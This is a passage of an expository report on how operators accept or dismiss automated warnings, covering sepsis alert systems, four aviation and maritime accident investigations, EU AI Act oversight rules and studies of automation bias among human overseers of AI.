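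Researchers at Johns Hopkins University developed the best-known counterexample, the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS). Three papers in 2022 described its results, its adoption and clinicians' opinions of it. *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* (Henry, Kornfield and colleagues, 2022), the paper on clinicians' opinions, also reports that TREWS produced 31,591 alerts over two years at five hospitals.

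| | Epic's original model | TREWS |
|---|---|---|
| Sepsis cases detected | 33% | 82% |
| How often it was right | 12% of flagged patients had sepsis | Clinicians confirmed sepsis in 38% of the alerts they evaluated |
| Alerts answered | No reliable overall figure | 89% |
| Patient outcomes | Not part of the 2021 test | Lower mortality when clinicians acted within three hours |

An alert counted as answered once a clinician had entered an evaluation, whether or not they agreed with it. Clinicians agreed with 38% of answered alerts, or about 34% of all alerts. They evaluated 53% of all alerts within an hour and 73% within three. Henry and colleagues say that users of most other systems typically respond to 6% to 45% of alerts, unless the hospital employs dedicated staff to handle them. Mirugwe cites one large health system where staff acknowledged 13% of alerts from Epic's model in 2023, but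 does not explain what counted as acknowledgement.

The evidence on outcomes is encouraging but not conclusive. *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine* (2025) reports that mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower when clinicians acted on a TREWS alert within three hours than when they did not. *The Potential of Artificial Intelligence in the Diagnosis and Prognosis of Sepsis* (2025) also reports that patients received antibiotics 1.85 hours sooner. But response time was not randomized. Clinicians may have responded sooner on well-staffed shifts, when care would have been better anyway, or when clearer symptoms made the right treatment obvious. The sickest patients may also have received the fastest attention, in which case the comparison would understate the benefit.

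### How clinicians came to use TREWS

Henry and colleagues interviewed 20 doctors and nurses at a 285-bed hospital that had used TREWS for at least six months. All 20 preferred it to the simpler alert they had before, which was based on fixed rules. One doctor called the older alert "irritating" because it kept asking for the same blood test, even for patients the doctor had already said did not have sepsis.

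None of the clinicians fully understood how TREWS worked, and some thought it checked measurements against fixed limits as the old alert had. They still came to trust it by watching what it did with different patients, hearing colleagues recommend it and reading about its tests. In Lee and See's terms, their trust rested mostly on performance and much less on process. They also saw TREWS as a "second pair of eyes" and kept responsibility for the diagnosis.

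After clinicians gave feedback, the developers made TREWS wait for a sign of organ dysfunction before it gave an alert. This decision probably mattered a great deal, because doctors could then examine the patient and see the reason for the alert. Waiting also reduced the advance warning, which is the main attraction of prediction. An earlier alert might save more lives if clinicians acted on it, but they would have less to check it against and might dismiss it.

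Henry and colleagues had some interest in a favourable account, since their affiliations included Bayesian Health, which sells clinical AI. They acknowledge that such a warm reception may not be typical. Some clinicians also worried that colleagues would follow a tool's recommendations and stop assessing patients themselves. The 89% response rate does not show whether this happens.

Mirugwe thinks that designing TREWS with clinicians was a major reason it did better than Epic's model, but warns against attributing the difference to a single cause. The two systems also differed in their training data, what they predicted and how much support hospitals gave them. The difference in accuracy alone could explain much of the difference in how clinicians received them. A nurse checking eight flagged patients would expect to find about one with sepsis using Epic's original model and three using TREWS.

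### Sepsis alerts since 2025

Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022. By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using it, while more than 100 organisations still used the original. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested both versions on 227,091 hospital visits in four US health systems. The new version performed better in all four systems. With each version's threshold set to detect 60% of cases, 13% to 26% of the patients flagged by the new version had sepsis, compared with 7% to 14% for the old one.

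The new model still produced mostly false alerts at Michigan because few patients there developed sepsis, about 4.1%, or 410 in every 10,000. The model detected 246 of those 410, but it also flagged 17% of the other 9,590 patients, which came to about 1,630 false alerts. So only 13% of flagged patients had sepsis, close to the 12% in the 2021 test, even though the new model is much better at finding cases.

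The figure also depends on what counts as one alert. The model recalculates each patient's risk every 15 minutes, so one patient can trigger many alerts. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) found that 14.5% of flagged patients developed sepsis at some point in their stay, but only about 4% of individual predictions above the threshold were right, or roughly one true alert for every 24 false ones. A hospital manager might think the tool acceptable based on the patient-level figure, but nurses on the ward have to deal with each alert.

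Hospitals can silence repeat alerts for the same patient. Wong and colleagues found that silencing them for eight hours after each alert would greatly reduce the number of alerts, but the remaining ones would be no more accurate. They recommend that each hospital test the model on its own patients, because the threshold needed to detect 60% of cases ranged from 14 to 37 on the model's 100-point scale. Their study did not measure how often clinicians answered the alerts or whether the alerts saved lives.

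*Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention* (2025), a systematic review of research in emergency care, found that only 3 of 11 studies measured what happened to patients or their treatment after a hospital introduced alerts. One of the three, a randomised trial in Thailand, compared machine-learning alerts with ordinary care. In the alert group, 68% of sepsis patients received antibiotics within an hour of arriving, compared with about 60% in the other group. Because the trial assigned alerts at random, it provides better evidence that alerts changed what clinicians did than the TREWS comparison does. Faster antibiotics should help patients with sepsis, but this result measures treatment rather than survival.

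### Why a response rate is not enough

Suppose two hospital wards each receive 100 sepsis alerts, of which 13 are true, and the staff of each ward act on 15. Staff on the first ward act on 12 true alerts and 3 false ones. Staff on the second act on 2 true alerts and 13 false ones, which is about what random choice would give. Both wards have a response rate of 15%, but the second overlooks 11 patients whose alerts were true, while the first overlooks one.

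Staff are right to override a useless alert. The staff on the first ward correctly dismissed 84 false alerts, and a manager who pressed them to answer more would send them to healthy patients, some of whom might get antibiotics they did not need. A ward that acted on all 100 alerts would have a perfect response rate but give 87 people unnecessary treatment. A low response rate to TCAS is more clearly a problem, because pilots have only seconds to respond and often cannot know what the other aircraft is about to do.

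To tell good judgment from distrust, researchers need separate records of how operators respond to true and false alerts. Wickens and colleagues separated the two for conflict alerts, and this changed their conclusion. Centres with more false alerts had more non-responses, which on its own would have looked like a cry-wolf effect. The researchers also needed to know when controllers acted, because a controller who turned an aircraft a minute before the alert would otherwise appear to have ignored it.

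Deciding afterwards which alerts were true can be difficult, because the response affects the evidence. If a controller turns an aircraft after a true conflict alert, the two aircraft stay apart and the alert may look false. A false sepsis alert can look true, because researchers commonly identify sepsis partly from orders for cultures and antibiotics, which a doctor may have placed because of the alert. Wong and colleagues acknowledge that this may have inflated the model's accuracy, although recorded sepsis rates did not change when hospitals introduced the new version.

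Recording operators' reasons would help too, but a busy clinician may click whichever reason closes the window fastest. Hospitals could instead have experienced doctors review a random sample of answered and dismissed alerts without telling them what the staff had decided. If the reviewers agreed with nearly all the dismissals, the hospital should improve the alert. If they found that many patients whose alerts were dismissed had needed treatment, the hospital would have to find out whether staff distrusted the alert, were too busy to answer or had looked and misjudged the patient. The FAA could do the same with rejected SMART recommendations, and companies could do it with the approvals and refusals that people give AI agents.

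## Accident investigations

Accident investigators have voice recordings, radar data and interviews, so they can often learn more about why operators acted as they did than they could from an alert log alone. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated three accidents relevant to operators' acceptance of automation, and its German counterpart investigated a fourth.

### Guam, 1997

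Korean Air flight 801, a Boeing 747 from Seoul, was approaching Guam at night in rain on 6 August 1997 when it hit Nimitz Hill, about 3 miles short of the airport. The crash killed 228 of the 254 people on board.

According to the NTSB's *Controlled Flight Into Terrain, Korean Air Flight 801* (2000), the airport's glideslope, a radio beam that guides pilots down to the runway at a steady angle, was out of service. The crew therefore had to descend in steps, staying above 2,000 feet until they passed a radio marker and above 1,440 feet until they passed a beacon on the hill. The captain, who had said 20 minutes earlier that he was sleepy, went below both heights too soon. He seemed confused about whether the glideslope was working, and he may have mistaken the distance to the beacon for the distance to the airport.

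The cockpit had its own ground proximity warning system. Twelve seconds before impact it called out "minimums", and about three seconds later it warned that the aircraft was sinking too fast. The first officer replied, "sink rate okay." He called for a climb 6 seconds before impact, and the captain acted about 2 seconds later. The NTSB calculated that the 747 would probably have cleared the hill by about 450 feet if the captain had begun to climb at the "minimums" call.

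Controllers should have had a much earlier warning. Guam's approach radar had included a minimum safe altitude warning since 1990, covering everything within 55 nautical miles. It produced so many false warnings that the Guam radar facility proposed software to suppress all warnings within 54 nautical miles. The FAA's regional office approved the change, which took effect in February 1995. This left the warning active only in a ring one nautical mile wide, less than 4% of the original area and far from the airport.

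The FAA had intended the suppression to be temporary, but it lasted two and a half years. An FAA inspection team noted it in July 1995 as an "informational" item, so nobody had to correct it. New software installed in April 1996 contained the same suppression, and a second inspection report, in April 1997, did not mention it.

The NTSB's simulation indicated that the original settings would have given the radar controller a visible and audible warning about 64 seconds before the crash. By then the crew had switched to the tower's frequency, so the radar controller would have had to call the tower controller, who could then warn the crew. The NTSB thought there would probably have been enough time for this. A separate system using long-range radar did produce a warning, but it was silent and came only 6 seconds before impact. The radar controller was covering three positions alone and was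 no longer watching the flight.

The NTSB named the crew's errors as the probable cause. It listed the suppressed warning as a contributing factor, along with the captain's fatigue, Korean Air's training and the FAA's poor management of the warning system.

The false warnings were a real problem. Controllers still got about 18 a day after the FAA restored the system with software adjusted to reduce them. But the FAA made these changes within 17 days of the crash, which suggests that it could have found a better compromise much sooner. Controllers who are tired of false warnings can still check the next one, unless their facility has switched the warnings off. Colleagues who arrive after that may never learn that the protection existed.

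It is unclear whether Guam's controllers wanted the warnings suppressed. The FAA's *Boeing 747-300*, a page on lessons from the accident, attributes the suppression to "reliability concerns", but the FAA could not explain its specific reasons to the NTSB. Managers or technicians, rather than the controllers who used the tool, may have decided to reject it.

After the crash, the FAA checked 192 of these warning systems and announced that all but two were working properly. A closer review at ten towers found wrong altitude settings affecting three facilities. At two of them, the settings were hundreds of feet too low because staff had entered heights above the ground instead of the heights above sea level that the software required. Few of the controllers interviewed remembered any detailed training on the system. The FAA then tightened management control over software changes and planned regular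 flight checks of the warnings.

### Überlingen, 2002

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Boeing 757 cargo jet and a Tupolev Tu-154 carrying more than 40 schoolchildren to Spain collided near Überlingen in southern Germany, killing all 71 people on board the two aircraft. The cargo jet had been flying north and the Tupolev west, both at 36,000 feet, in airspace that the Swiss company Skyguide controlled from Zurich.

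*Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), from Germany's air accident investigation bureau (BFU), and its appendices reconstruct the last minute before the collision. The Zurich controller noticed the conflict late. He told the Tupolev's crew to descend 43 seconds before impact. Seven seconds after his instruction, TCAS issued coordinated instructions for the Tupolev to climb and the 757 to descend.

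The 757's crew followed the TCAS advisory to descend. In the Tupolev's cockpit, according to the BFU's transcript, one pilot said, "It says climb," and another answered, "He is guiding us down." The controller could not see the TCAS advisories, and he repeated his instruction to descend. He also told the Tupolev's crew that the other aircraft was ahead to their right, although it was coming from their left. TCAS issued an advisory for the 757 to descend faster 22 seconds before the collision, and one for the Tupolev to climb faster 8 seconds before it. The aircraft collided at 34,890 feet.

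The aircraft would probably have stayed apart if both crews had followed the controller or both had followed TCAS. The controller had not told the 757's crew to change height, so for them, following him would have meant staying level.

| | Tupolev climbs, as TCAS advised | Tupolev descends, as the controller instructed |
|---|---|---|
| **757 descends, as TCAS advised** | Tupolev passes above | Collision |
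| **757 stays level** | Tupolev passes above | Tupolev passes about 1,100 feet below |

The danger came from mixing the two sources of instructions. A crew that trusts TCAS completely is safe only if the other crew follows it too or at least does nothing to counteract it. Each pilot's acceptance of TCAS therefore affects people in another aircraft, who cannot know whether that pilot accepts it. The BFU concluded that TCAS makes sense only if crews worldwide rely on it, so the only possible rule was to follow the advisory at once and then tell the controller.

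The rules in 2002 were less clear. FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism* reported that the BFU found ICAO's procedures ambiguous and that national regulators and equipment manufacturers had interpreted them differently. One manual for the Tupolev treated the controller's instructions as a main safeguard against collision and TCAS as an additional aid. Other guidance prohibited manoeuvring against a TCAS advisory. A crew already descending on a controller's order could find support for continuing in the Tupolev manual.

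The crew's decision to follow the controller is weak evidence that they distrusted TCAS, because the controller had told them to descend, the aircraft was already descending, and their manual appeared to rank the controller first.

Ground systems that might have prevented the conflict were not fully working. Skyguide was doing maintenance on its radar computers that night, which removed the visual conflict alert from the controller's display, and he did not know it was missing. The main telephone system was also out of service, and the backup line was faulty. Controllers in Karlsruhe, Germany, saw a conflict alert about two minutes before the collision and repeatedly tried to phone Zurich, but could not get through.

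The Zurich controller was also working alone at two workstations while his colleague rested. He had to help a delayed flight land at another airport, which took much of his attention in the last few minutes before the collision. The BFU found that Skyguide's managers had for years tolerated one controller working alone at night. It named the controller's late instruction and the Tupolev crew's descent against the TCAS advisory as immediate causes. It also blamed the inconsistent rules and Skyguide's management.

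In November 2003, before the BFU published its report, ICAO clarified that a TCAS advisory takes priority over a controller's instruction unless following the advisory would endanger the aircraft. Engineers also revised the TCAS software to make it better at reversing its advice when one aircraft moves the wrong way. Since December 2015, the European Union has required this version, 7.1, on all aircraft that must carry TCAS. ICAO's clarification removed a source of confusion, but the European measurements from 20 years after the accident show that pilots still do not always respond promptly or strongly enough.

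### The Royal Majesty, 1995

The cruise ship *Royal Majesty* left Bermuda for Boston at about midday on 9 June 1995. The next night, it ran aground on a shoal east of Nantucket, Massachusetts, with 1,509 people on board. Nobody was hurt, but the accident cost about $7 million in damage and lost revenue. The NTSB's *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997) reports that the ship ran aground about 17 miles from where the officers on watch thought it was.

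About 52 minutes after the ship sailed, the cable to its GPS antenna came loose. The receiver lost the satellite signal and switched to dead reckoning, which estimates position from compass heading and speed. The autopilot kept steering by that estimate, which did not account for the wind and current that were gradually pushing the ship west.

The signal was missing for about 33 and a half hours. The 17-mile error grew over that time by an average of about half a mile an hour, or 50 feet a minute, so each position would have looked plausible beside the one before it. The display showed latitude and longitude as it always did, and the ship appeared to be exactly on its planned track because the autopilot was steering to keep the estimated position on that track.

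The officers checked the ship's position by plotting it on a paper chart every hour, but they took the figures from the same GPS receiver, so their check repeated its error. The autopilot also compared the GPS position with its own estimate, but both now came from dead reckoning with the same compass and speed readings, so they matched.

The bridge had an independent source of position, a receiver for Loran-C, a navigation system that used radio stations on land and was expected to be reasonably accurate in that area. In its recommendations after the accident, the NTSB (1997) pointed out that the ship's navigation system could have used both the GPS and Loran-C receivers. The officers could also have compared the two, but they regarded Loran-C as a backup in case GPS failed, and they did not realise that GPS had failed.

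The GPS receiver's warning was easy to miss. The receiver beeped for about a second and then displayed small letters indicating dead reckoning. The NTSB blamed both the design of the equipment and its layout on the bridge. The installers had not set up the receiver to send its mode to the autopilot, and the autopilot's programmers had not programmed it to recognise the other signs of invalid data.

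The officers also missed evidence outside the ship. One mistook the radar echo of a different buoy for the buoy he expected to pass. Another told the captain he had seen the next buoy when he had not. According to Professional Mariner, lookouts reported high red lights and later "blue and white water dead ahead", but the officer in charge took no action. The captain had been told about the buoy but not the lights, so he had good reason to think the voyage was going as planned.

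The NTSB's probable cause included the officers' overreliance on the bridge system, their inadequate training, the system's poor design and the second officer's failure to act on several signs that the ship was off course. Contributing factors were weak international standards for training officers and for designing, installing and testing such systems. The NTSB recommended changes to the equipment as well as better training, because even a more careful officer would have seen a display that made an estimated position look like a satellite position.

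These officers fully accepted their tool. Their trust was reasonable when the GPS had a satellite signal, since it had probably been right on every earlier voyage. But their trust did not fall when the receiver switched to dead reckoning, for which it was far too high. In Lee and See's terms, their trust had poor resolution and specificity. A survey that afternoon would have shown that they were satisfied with the system, and a usage log would have shown that it was on all day.

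As Moray cautioned, a missed fault does not prove complacency, but the evidence for complacency is stronger in the *Royal Majesty* accident than in many others. The officers had a second receiver, and their hourly plots gave them more than 30 chances to compare the two. Each comparison would have taken about a minute, and any made late in the voyage would have revealed an error of many miles.

### Washington, 2025

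On the night of 29 January 2025, an Army Black Hawk helicopter collided with American Airlines flight 5342 over the Potomac River, about half a mile from Reagan National Airport. All 67 people on the two aircraft died. The NTSB's *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026) examines the controller's conflict alert in detail.

One controller was handling both the airport's landing traffic and the helicopters passing it. He had asked the airliner's crew to switch to a different runway, which took them across the helicopter's route. About two minutes before the collision, he told the helicopter crew about the airliner and said it was "circling" to that runway. The helicopter's recorder did not capture the word "circling", so the crew probably did not hear it. The helicopter's instructor pilot said he had the traffic in sight and asked to keep clear of it visually, and the controller agreed.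 The airliner was then 6.5 nautical miles away and was one of five aircraft approaching in the dark. The NTSB concluded that the helicopter crew had not positively identified it.

Ninety seconds before the collision, the controller was responsible for 12 aircraft, including five helicopters. The conflict alert came less than half a minute before impact.

| Seconds before the collision | What happened |
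|---|---|
| 26 | The conflict alert starts while the controller is dealing with a medical helicopter |
| 20 | The controller asks the Army crew whether they have the airliner in sight; at about the same time, the airliner's crew hear "Traffic, traffic" from TCAS |
| 17 | The controller tells the Army crew to pass behind the airliner, but one of them presses a microphone switch and blocks most of the message |
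| 15 | The instructor pilot says they have the aircraft in sight and again asks to keep clear visually; the controller approves |
| 7 | The conflict alert stops, restarting only at about the moment of impact |
| 5 | Another arriving airliner calls the controller |

The two aircraft were 1.6 miles apart when the alert started, according to the NTSB (2026). FAA rules called for the controller to issue a safety alert, which tells a pilot where the other aircraft is and, if feasible, which way to turn or climb "immediately". He gave neither crew a safety alert, and instead asked a question and said "pass behind". The NTSB attributed this choice to workload, since those steps take less thought than working out positions and an escape manoeuvre. It concluded that a standard safety alert to either crew could have allowed them to avoid the collision.

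Staff in that tower told investigators that they heard conflict alerts "often" and that the alerts were "pretty common", including for aircraft already flying away from each other. Five separate alerts sounded in the last 18 minutes before the accident. An alert sounds and looks the same whichever of three calculations triggers it, so controllers have to work out for themselves how serious it is.

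To judge how many such alerts are useful, the NTSB used a 2007 analysis by Kenneth Allendoerfer and colleagues of 607 conflict alerts from 22 US facilities. Controllers made no response to 44% of the alerts at approach controls and towers. In 67% of the cases where they did act, they had acted before the alert. An estimated 81% to 87% of alerts were nuisances.

The NTSB warned that nuisance rates this high may make controllers less sensitive to critical alerts. In her presentation to the board, *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342*, Wilson (2026) also called desensitisation "a concern". Neither said that the controller had ignored the alert, and the timeline suggests that he did not. He contacted the helicopter about 6 seconds after the alert started, once he had finished with another pilot. He recalled noticing the conflict during his own scan, so the alert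 may not have prompted him.

A prompt response can still be too mild. If four in five alerts need no action, asking the pilot a question will usually seem enough, and a controller may do the same for the fifth. A heavy workload or confidence that the helicopter crew could see the airliner would produce the same behaviour. The evidence is not enough to tell these explanations apart, but the prompt response counts against a simple cry-wolf effect, in which frequent false alarms lead people to ignore alerts or respond late.

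The controller's confidence in the helicopter crew may have mattered more than his opinion of the alert. Controllers at the airport relied heavily on pilots to keep clear of other aircraft by sight, because this kept traffic moving and reduced their workload. The practice had worked many times before. The NTSB named this overreliance in its probable cause, along with a helicopter route placed too close to a runway's approach path, the FAA's failure to act on known risks, and the crew's failure to keep clear of the airliner.

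The airliner's TCAS gave a traffic warning but no instruction to climb or descend, because the system suppresses such instructions below 900 feet during a descent. Its designers set that limit partly because TCAS often gives unnecessary instructions near airports, where aircraft routinely pass close together. Unlike the suppression at Guam, this limit was published, so pilots could know about it. In the NTSB's simulations, a newer system that could give instructions at lower heights reduced the risk of this collision by more than 90%. But lowering the limit would bring back some unwanted instructions when pilots are close to the ground and busy landing, so the NTSB asked the FAA to evaluate the change before requiring it.

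The FAA restricted helicopter traffic near the airport immediately after the accident and removed the dangerous section of the route from its charts in March 2025. In January 2026, the NTSB asked the FAA to make conflict alerts reflect how severe each conflict is and to train controllers on the improved system. An FAA manager had testified that alerts could use different colours or sounds. Distinguishing alerts by severity could help a busy controller decide which one to deal with first, though it would not reduce the number of alerts.

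### Selection and hindsight

Accident investigators study failures, so their reports cannot show how often the same behaviour is harmless. They do not write reports about a controller who dismisses a false alert and lands everyone safely, or about the thousands of voyages on which officers trusted GPS and arrived where they expected. If operators dismissed an alert before 8 of 10 accidents, but also dismiss 80% of alerts on ordinary days, there is no sign that dismissing them made an accident more likely.

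Warning systems' successes are just as hard to see. A pilot who climbs after a TCAS advisory and misses another aircraft by 500 feet may file a short report or none. Four accidents therefore cannot show whether too little acceptance is a more common problem than too much, and four others might have given a different impression.

Hindsight also makes the right choice look obvious. Investigators in Washington knew which two of the controller's 12 aircraft would collide. They could match radar tracks with recordings from both cockpits to the second, and they knew that the words "pass behind" had not reached the helicopter. The controller knew none of this and had just heard an experienced pilot say that he could see the traffic. On the *Royal Majesty*, the high red lights would alarm anyone who knew that the ship was 17 miles off course, but an officer who was sure of the ship's position would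 only find them odd.

Investigators can reduce this bias by reconstructing what each person could have known at the time. Johnson (2004), in *Review of the BFU's Überlingen Accident Report*, described that collision separately from the viewpoints of the two crews and the controller. From the controller's position, repeating the instruction to descend was a sensible way to make sure the crew followed it. It looks reckless only to someone who also knows what instructions the pilots were getting from TCAS.

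Claims about what would have prevented an accident need similar care. At Guam, a working warning would have helped only if the radar controller had noticed it, the tower had received the message, the tower controller had warned the crew and the captain had climbed at once. If each step had a 90% chance of success, all four would have succeeded about 66% of the time. The chance that the captain would have climbed at once may have been below 90%, because he did not react to his cockpit warnings until about 4 seconds before impact.

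## Human oversight of AI: legal duties and tests of overseers

The officers of the *Royal Majesty* were supposed to notice when an automated system went wrong, but their equipment made that hard. The European Union's AI Act will give many more people this kind of job. Article 14 requires companies that build "high-risk" AI systems, such as those used in hiring, lending and policing, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively.

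### What Article 14 requires

According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, oversight should prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including when people misuse a system in ways the provider could have foreseen. The provider (the company that develops the system) must build safeguards into it, specify measures for the deployer (the organisation that uses it), or do both. As far as is appropriate to the case, the people assigned to oversee the system must be able to:

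1. understand what it can and cannot do, and monitor it for faults and unexpected behaviour;
2. remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely on its output automatically or too much;
3. interpret its output correctly;
4. decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
5. intervene, or stop it with a button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

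Article 14 requires providers to make oversight possible but places no duty on the overseers themselves. Under Article 26, deployers have to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and support them.

The provision on automation bias is weaker than it may sound because it concerns awareness of the bias, and a person can know about a bias and still have it. A provider might try to comply by putting a warning in the manual and a slide in the training course, but neither would make a tired reviewer check the two-hundredth case of the day more carefully.

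Article 14 is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as matching faces on a street camera to a list of names. Two competent people must separately verify a match before the deployer acts on it. EU or national law can waive this requirement for police and border authorities where it would be disproportionate. If each reviewer misses one false match in ten, and their judgments are independent, both will miss one in 100. But if the second reviewer copies the first reviewer's answer half the time, both will miss 5.5 in 100.

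These rules do not apply yet. They were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation that came into force six days earlier postponed them. The new date for stand-alone systems, including those used in employment, education and law enforcement, is 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review. For high-risk AI embedded in products, it is 2 August 2028, according to Leaseurope (2026), the European leasing industry's federation.

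Regulators will also have to decide how to test whether oversight works. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) contrasts checklists, which are simple but may miss ineffective oversight, with experiments, which are expensive and depend on the setting. Regulators can use a checklist to confirm that a stop button exists and that the overseers attended a course. In an experiment, testers would give the overseers some wrong outputs and count how many they caught.

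### The aviation agency's proposals

The AI Act applies to aviation mainly through the sector's own safety rules. Its Article 108 amends the EU's basic aviation regulation, and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is writing detailed requirements in response. EASA published its first proposal in November 2025 and took public comments until March 2026. AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported in September that the agency had not yet responded to them. A second proposal will apply the general requirements to particular fields.

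EASA classifies AI systems into levels by how much authority people hand over to them. *Navigating the Runway*, Halldale's article for the aviation training industry, describes these levels, as does *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), mefby's personal essay on EASA's latest concept paper.

| Level | What the AI does | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| 1A | Improves the information a person sees | Makes every decision |
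| 1B | Helps choose a decision or action | Makes every decision |
| 2A | Acts automatically to help the person reach a goal | Supervises and can override |
| 2B | Works with the person toward a shared goal | Supervises and can override |
| 3A | Decides and acts with full authority | Can step in from a distance |
| 3B | Decides and acts with full authority | Cannot override |

FAST would probably have been at Level 1B, as SMART would be now, because people decide whether to follow their suggestions. At Level 2, the software acts unless someone stops it. The controllers in Bekier's survey became unwilling to accept automation at roughly this point. A regulator could therefore be relying on human supervision as a safeguard where controllers least want to provide it.

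The first proposal covers only Levels 1 and 2. According to *How EASA is Building Trustworthy AI for Safer Skies*, a post on the drone-rules blog 120magl, it excludes systems whose failure could be catastrophic and those that keep learning while in use. EASA's (2026) concept paper, released for comment in June, extends to Level 3, where the human user may be "remotely present, or not present during the operation". Mefby's essay describes two forms of oversight the paper would provide at this level: remote oversight, in which a person intervenes when the system gives an alert, and delegated oversight, in which a separate automated system monitors in the person's place.

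Remote oversight depends on an effective alert. The alert from the *Royal Majesty*'s GPS receiver was a beep that lasted about a second. Delegated oversight may be more reliable than oversight by a bored human, but it is hard to reconcile with Article 14, which requires that "natural persons" be able to oversee the system.

In *EASA's Approach to Artificial Intelligence in Aviation*, a paper for Asia-Pacific regulators, EASA (2026) accepts that putting a human "in the loop" is not enough. It suggests that regulators ask whether the person's expected role is realistic in both normal and abnormal operations. It also proposes that some AI tools may not need formal qualification if people fully and independently verify their output. That is reasonable as long as the verification continues. If a maintenance planner checked every output at first but only one in ten after a year without an error,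 the organisation would be relying on a tool that nobody had qualified, while its paperwork still described full verification.

The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, objects to giving AI systems even limited operational authority. In Halldale's article, it calls for human operators to remain the only decision-makers. Pilots have jobs to protect, but their objection also raises the practical question of whether a person who rarely has to act at Level 2 will be able to act well.

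### Can people do what the rules assume?

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Ben Green (2021) surveyed 41 policies that call for human oversight and argues that they have two flaws. The first is that people are generally unable to perform the oversight the policies assign to them. The second is that the policies therefore make it easier for governments to adopt faulty algorithms, because officials can answer criticism by pointing to the human reviewer, and vendors and agencies can avoid responsibility for the harm.

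Green proposes shifting the burden of proof to the institution. An agency would first have to justify using the algorithm and show evidence that the planned human oversight works. It could adopt the algorithm only after public review of this justification and democratic approval. In a policy brief on the AI Act, Walter (2023) similarly argues that people should monitor AI only where they have been proved to prevent harm in that kind of case. The brief cites an online experiment by Biermann and colleagues in which participants could not identify and improve incorrect recommendations from an algorithm.

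The broadest evidence comes from *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone, 2024), which combined 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did better than people working alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI. For example, if the AI alone is right 90% of the time and the person alone 80%, the two together might be right 86% of the time.

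Adding the AI improved people's performance when they were better than it at the task, but when the AI was better, adding people made the results worse, presumably because they overrode good advice or could not tell which advice was bad. The experiments date from 2020 to 2023. AI systems have improved greatly since then, so adding a person probably now lowers average performance on more tasks.

That is a serious problem for anyone who wants human involvement to improve accuracy, but less so for oversight meant to prevent rare disasters. An overseer who wrongly rejects 50 good suggestions but stops one that would have caused a collision lowers average accuracy and is still worth having. Most laboratory tasks cannot measure this benefit because they count every mistake equally. Vaccaro and colleagues also compared each combination with whichever partner turned out to perform better alone, which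 an organisation may not know in advance.

Other experiments have tested how professionals respond to wrong advice. Thomas Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to assess mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. When the suggestion was right, inexperienced radiologists gave the correct rating about 80% of the time and very experienced ones about 82%. When it was wrong, these figures fell to about 20% and 46%, so even the very experienced radiologists were wrong more often than right.

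Training in the weaknesses of AI may not be enough either. Ihsan Qazi and colleagues (2025) ran a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan, all of whom had taken a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate a chatbot's answers critically. Each doctor diagnosed six written cases with a chatbot's recommendations. For half the doctors, the researchers put deliberate errors into the recommendations for three of the cases. Those doctors scored about 73% on average, compared with 85% for the others. These doctors had just learned to be wary of AI, and Article 14's only specific requirement on automation bias is awareness.

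A deployer may achieve more by having overseers record their own decision before they see the AI's. In two experiments by Ujué Agudo and colleagues (2024), participants judged whether defendants were guilty, with support from what they believed was an AI system. Incorrect support reduced their accuracy most when they saw it before making their own judgment. Deciding first gives up most of the time the AI would have saved, so it makes sense mainly where mistakes are serious and there is time to think.

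There is also evidence from real work that people can catch an algorithm's mistakes. Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova (2020) studied a US child welfare hotline where a technical fault had caused a risk-scoring tool to display some wrong scores. Staff were less likely to follow the tool's recommendation when the score was wrong, although they didn't know about the fault. They could compare the score with the call itself and the family's records, whereas participants in online experiments often have little except the algorithm's answer and their own guess.

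In a 2025 paper on human oversight of automated decisions, the European Data Protection Supervisor, which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data, treats oversight as effective only under certain conditions, including that the person has the means to intervene, enough relevant information and real freedom to override the decision. Philosophers and psychologists led by Sarah Sterz proposed a similar list in 2024, which also requires overseers to have self-control and the right intentions. For example, a reviewer whose bonus depends on clearing cases quickly may have every power in Article 14 of the EU AI Act but little reason to use it.

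These conditions only partly address Green's argument. A working overseer needs them, but an organisation could meet them all and still have an overseer who misses most errors, so his demand for evidence from the particular setting would remain reasonable. But his argument does not imply that removing the person would be safer, since the same faulty algorithm would then run with nobody to catch even its obvious mistakes.

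### Who takes the blame

If overseers often cannot prevent failures, it matters who is blamed for them. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) argued that when a complex automated system fails, the nearest human tends to take the blame despite having had limited control over it. She compared the operator to the front of a car, which crumples in a crash to protect the driver, because damage to the operator's reputation protects the technology and the company behind it. Her cases include the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the 2009 crash of Air France flight 447, whose pilots had to take over suddenly when the autopilot disconnected.

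Official investigations sometimes find fault beyond the operators. After the *Royal Majesty* grounding, the NTSB blamed the system's design as well as the officers, and after the Überlingen collision, the German investigators criticised Skyguide's management. But newspapers, employers and courts also assign blame, and they may be less interested in how a display was designed.

Mei, Cannon and colleagues (2025), in *Public trust and blame attribution in human-AI interactions*, tested how the British public assigns blame. They surveyed a convenience sample of 301 people and a nationally representative one of 988. Each participant read about air traffic control and driving under one of three arrangements:

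- The AI was a tool that analysed information for a human operator.
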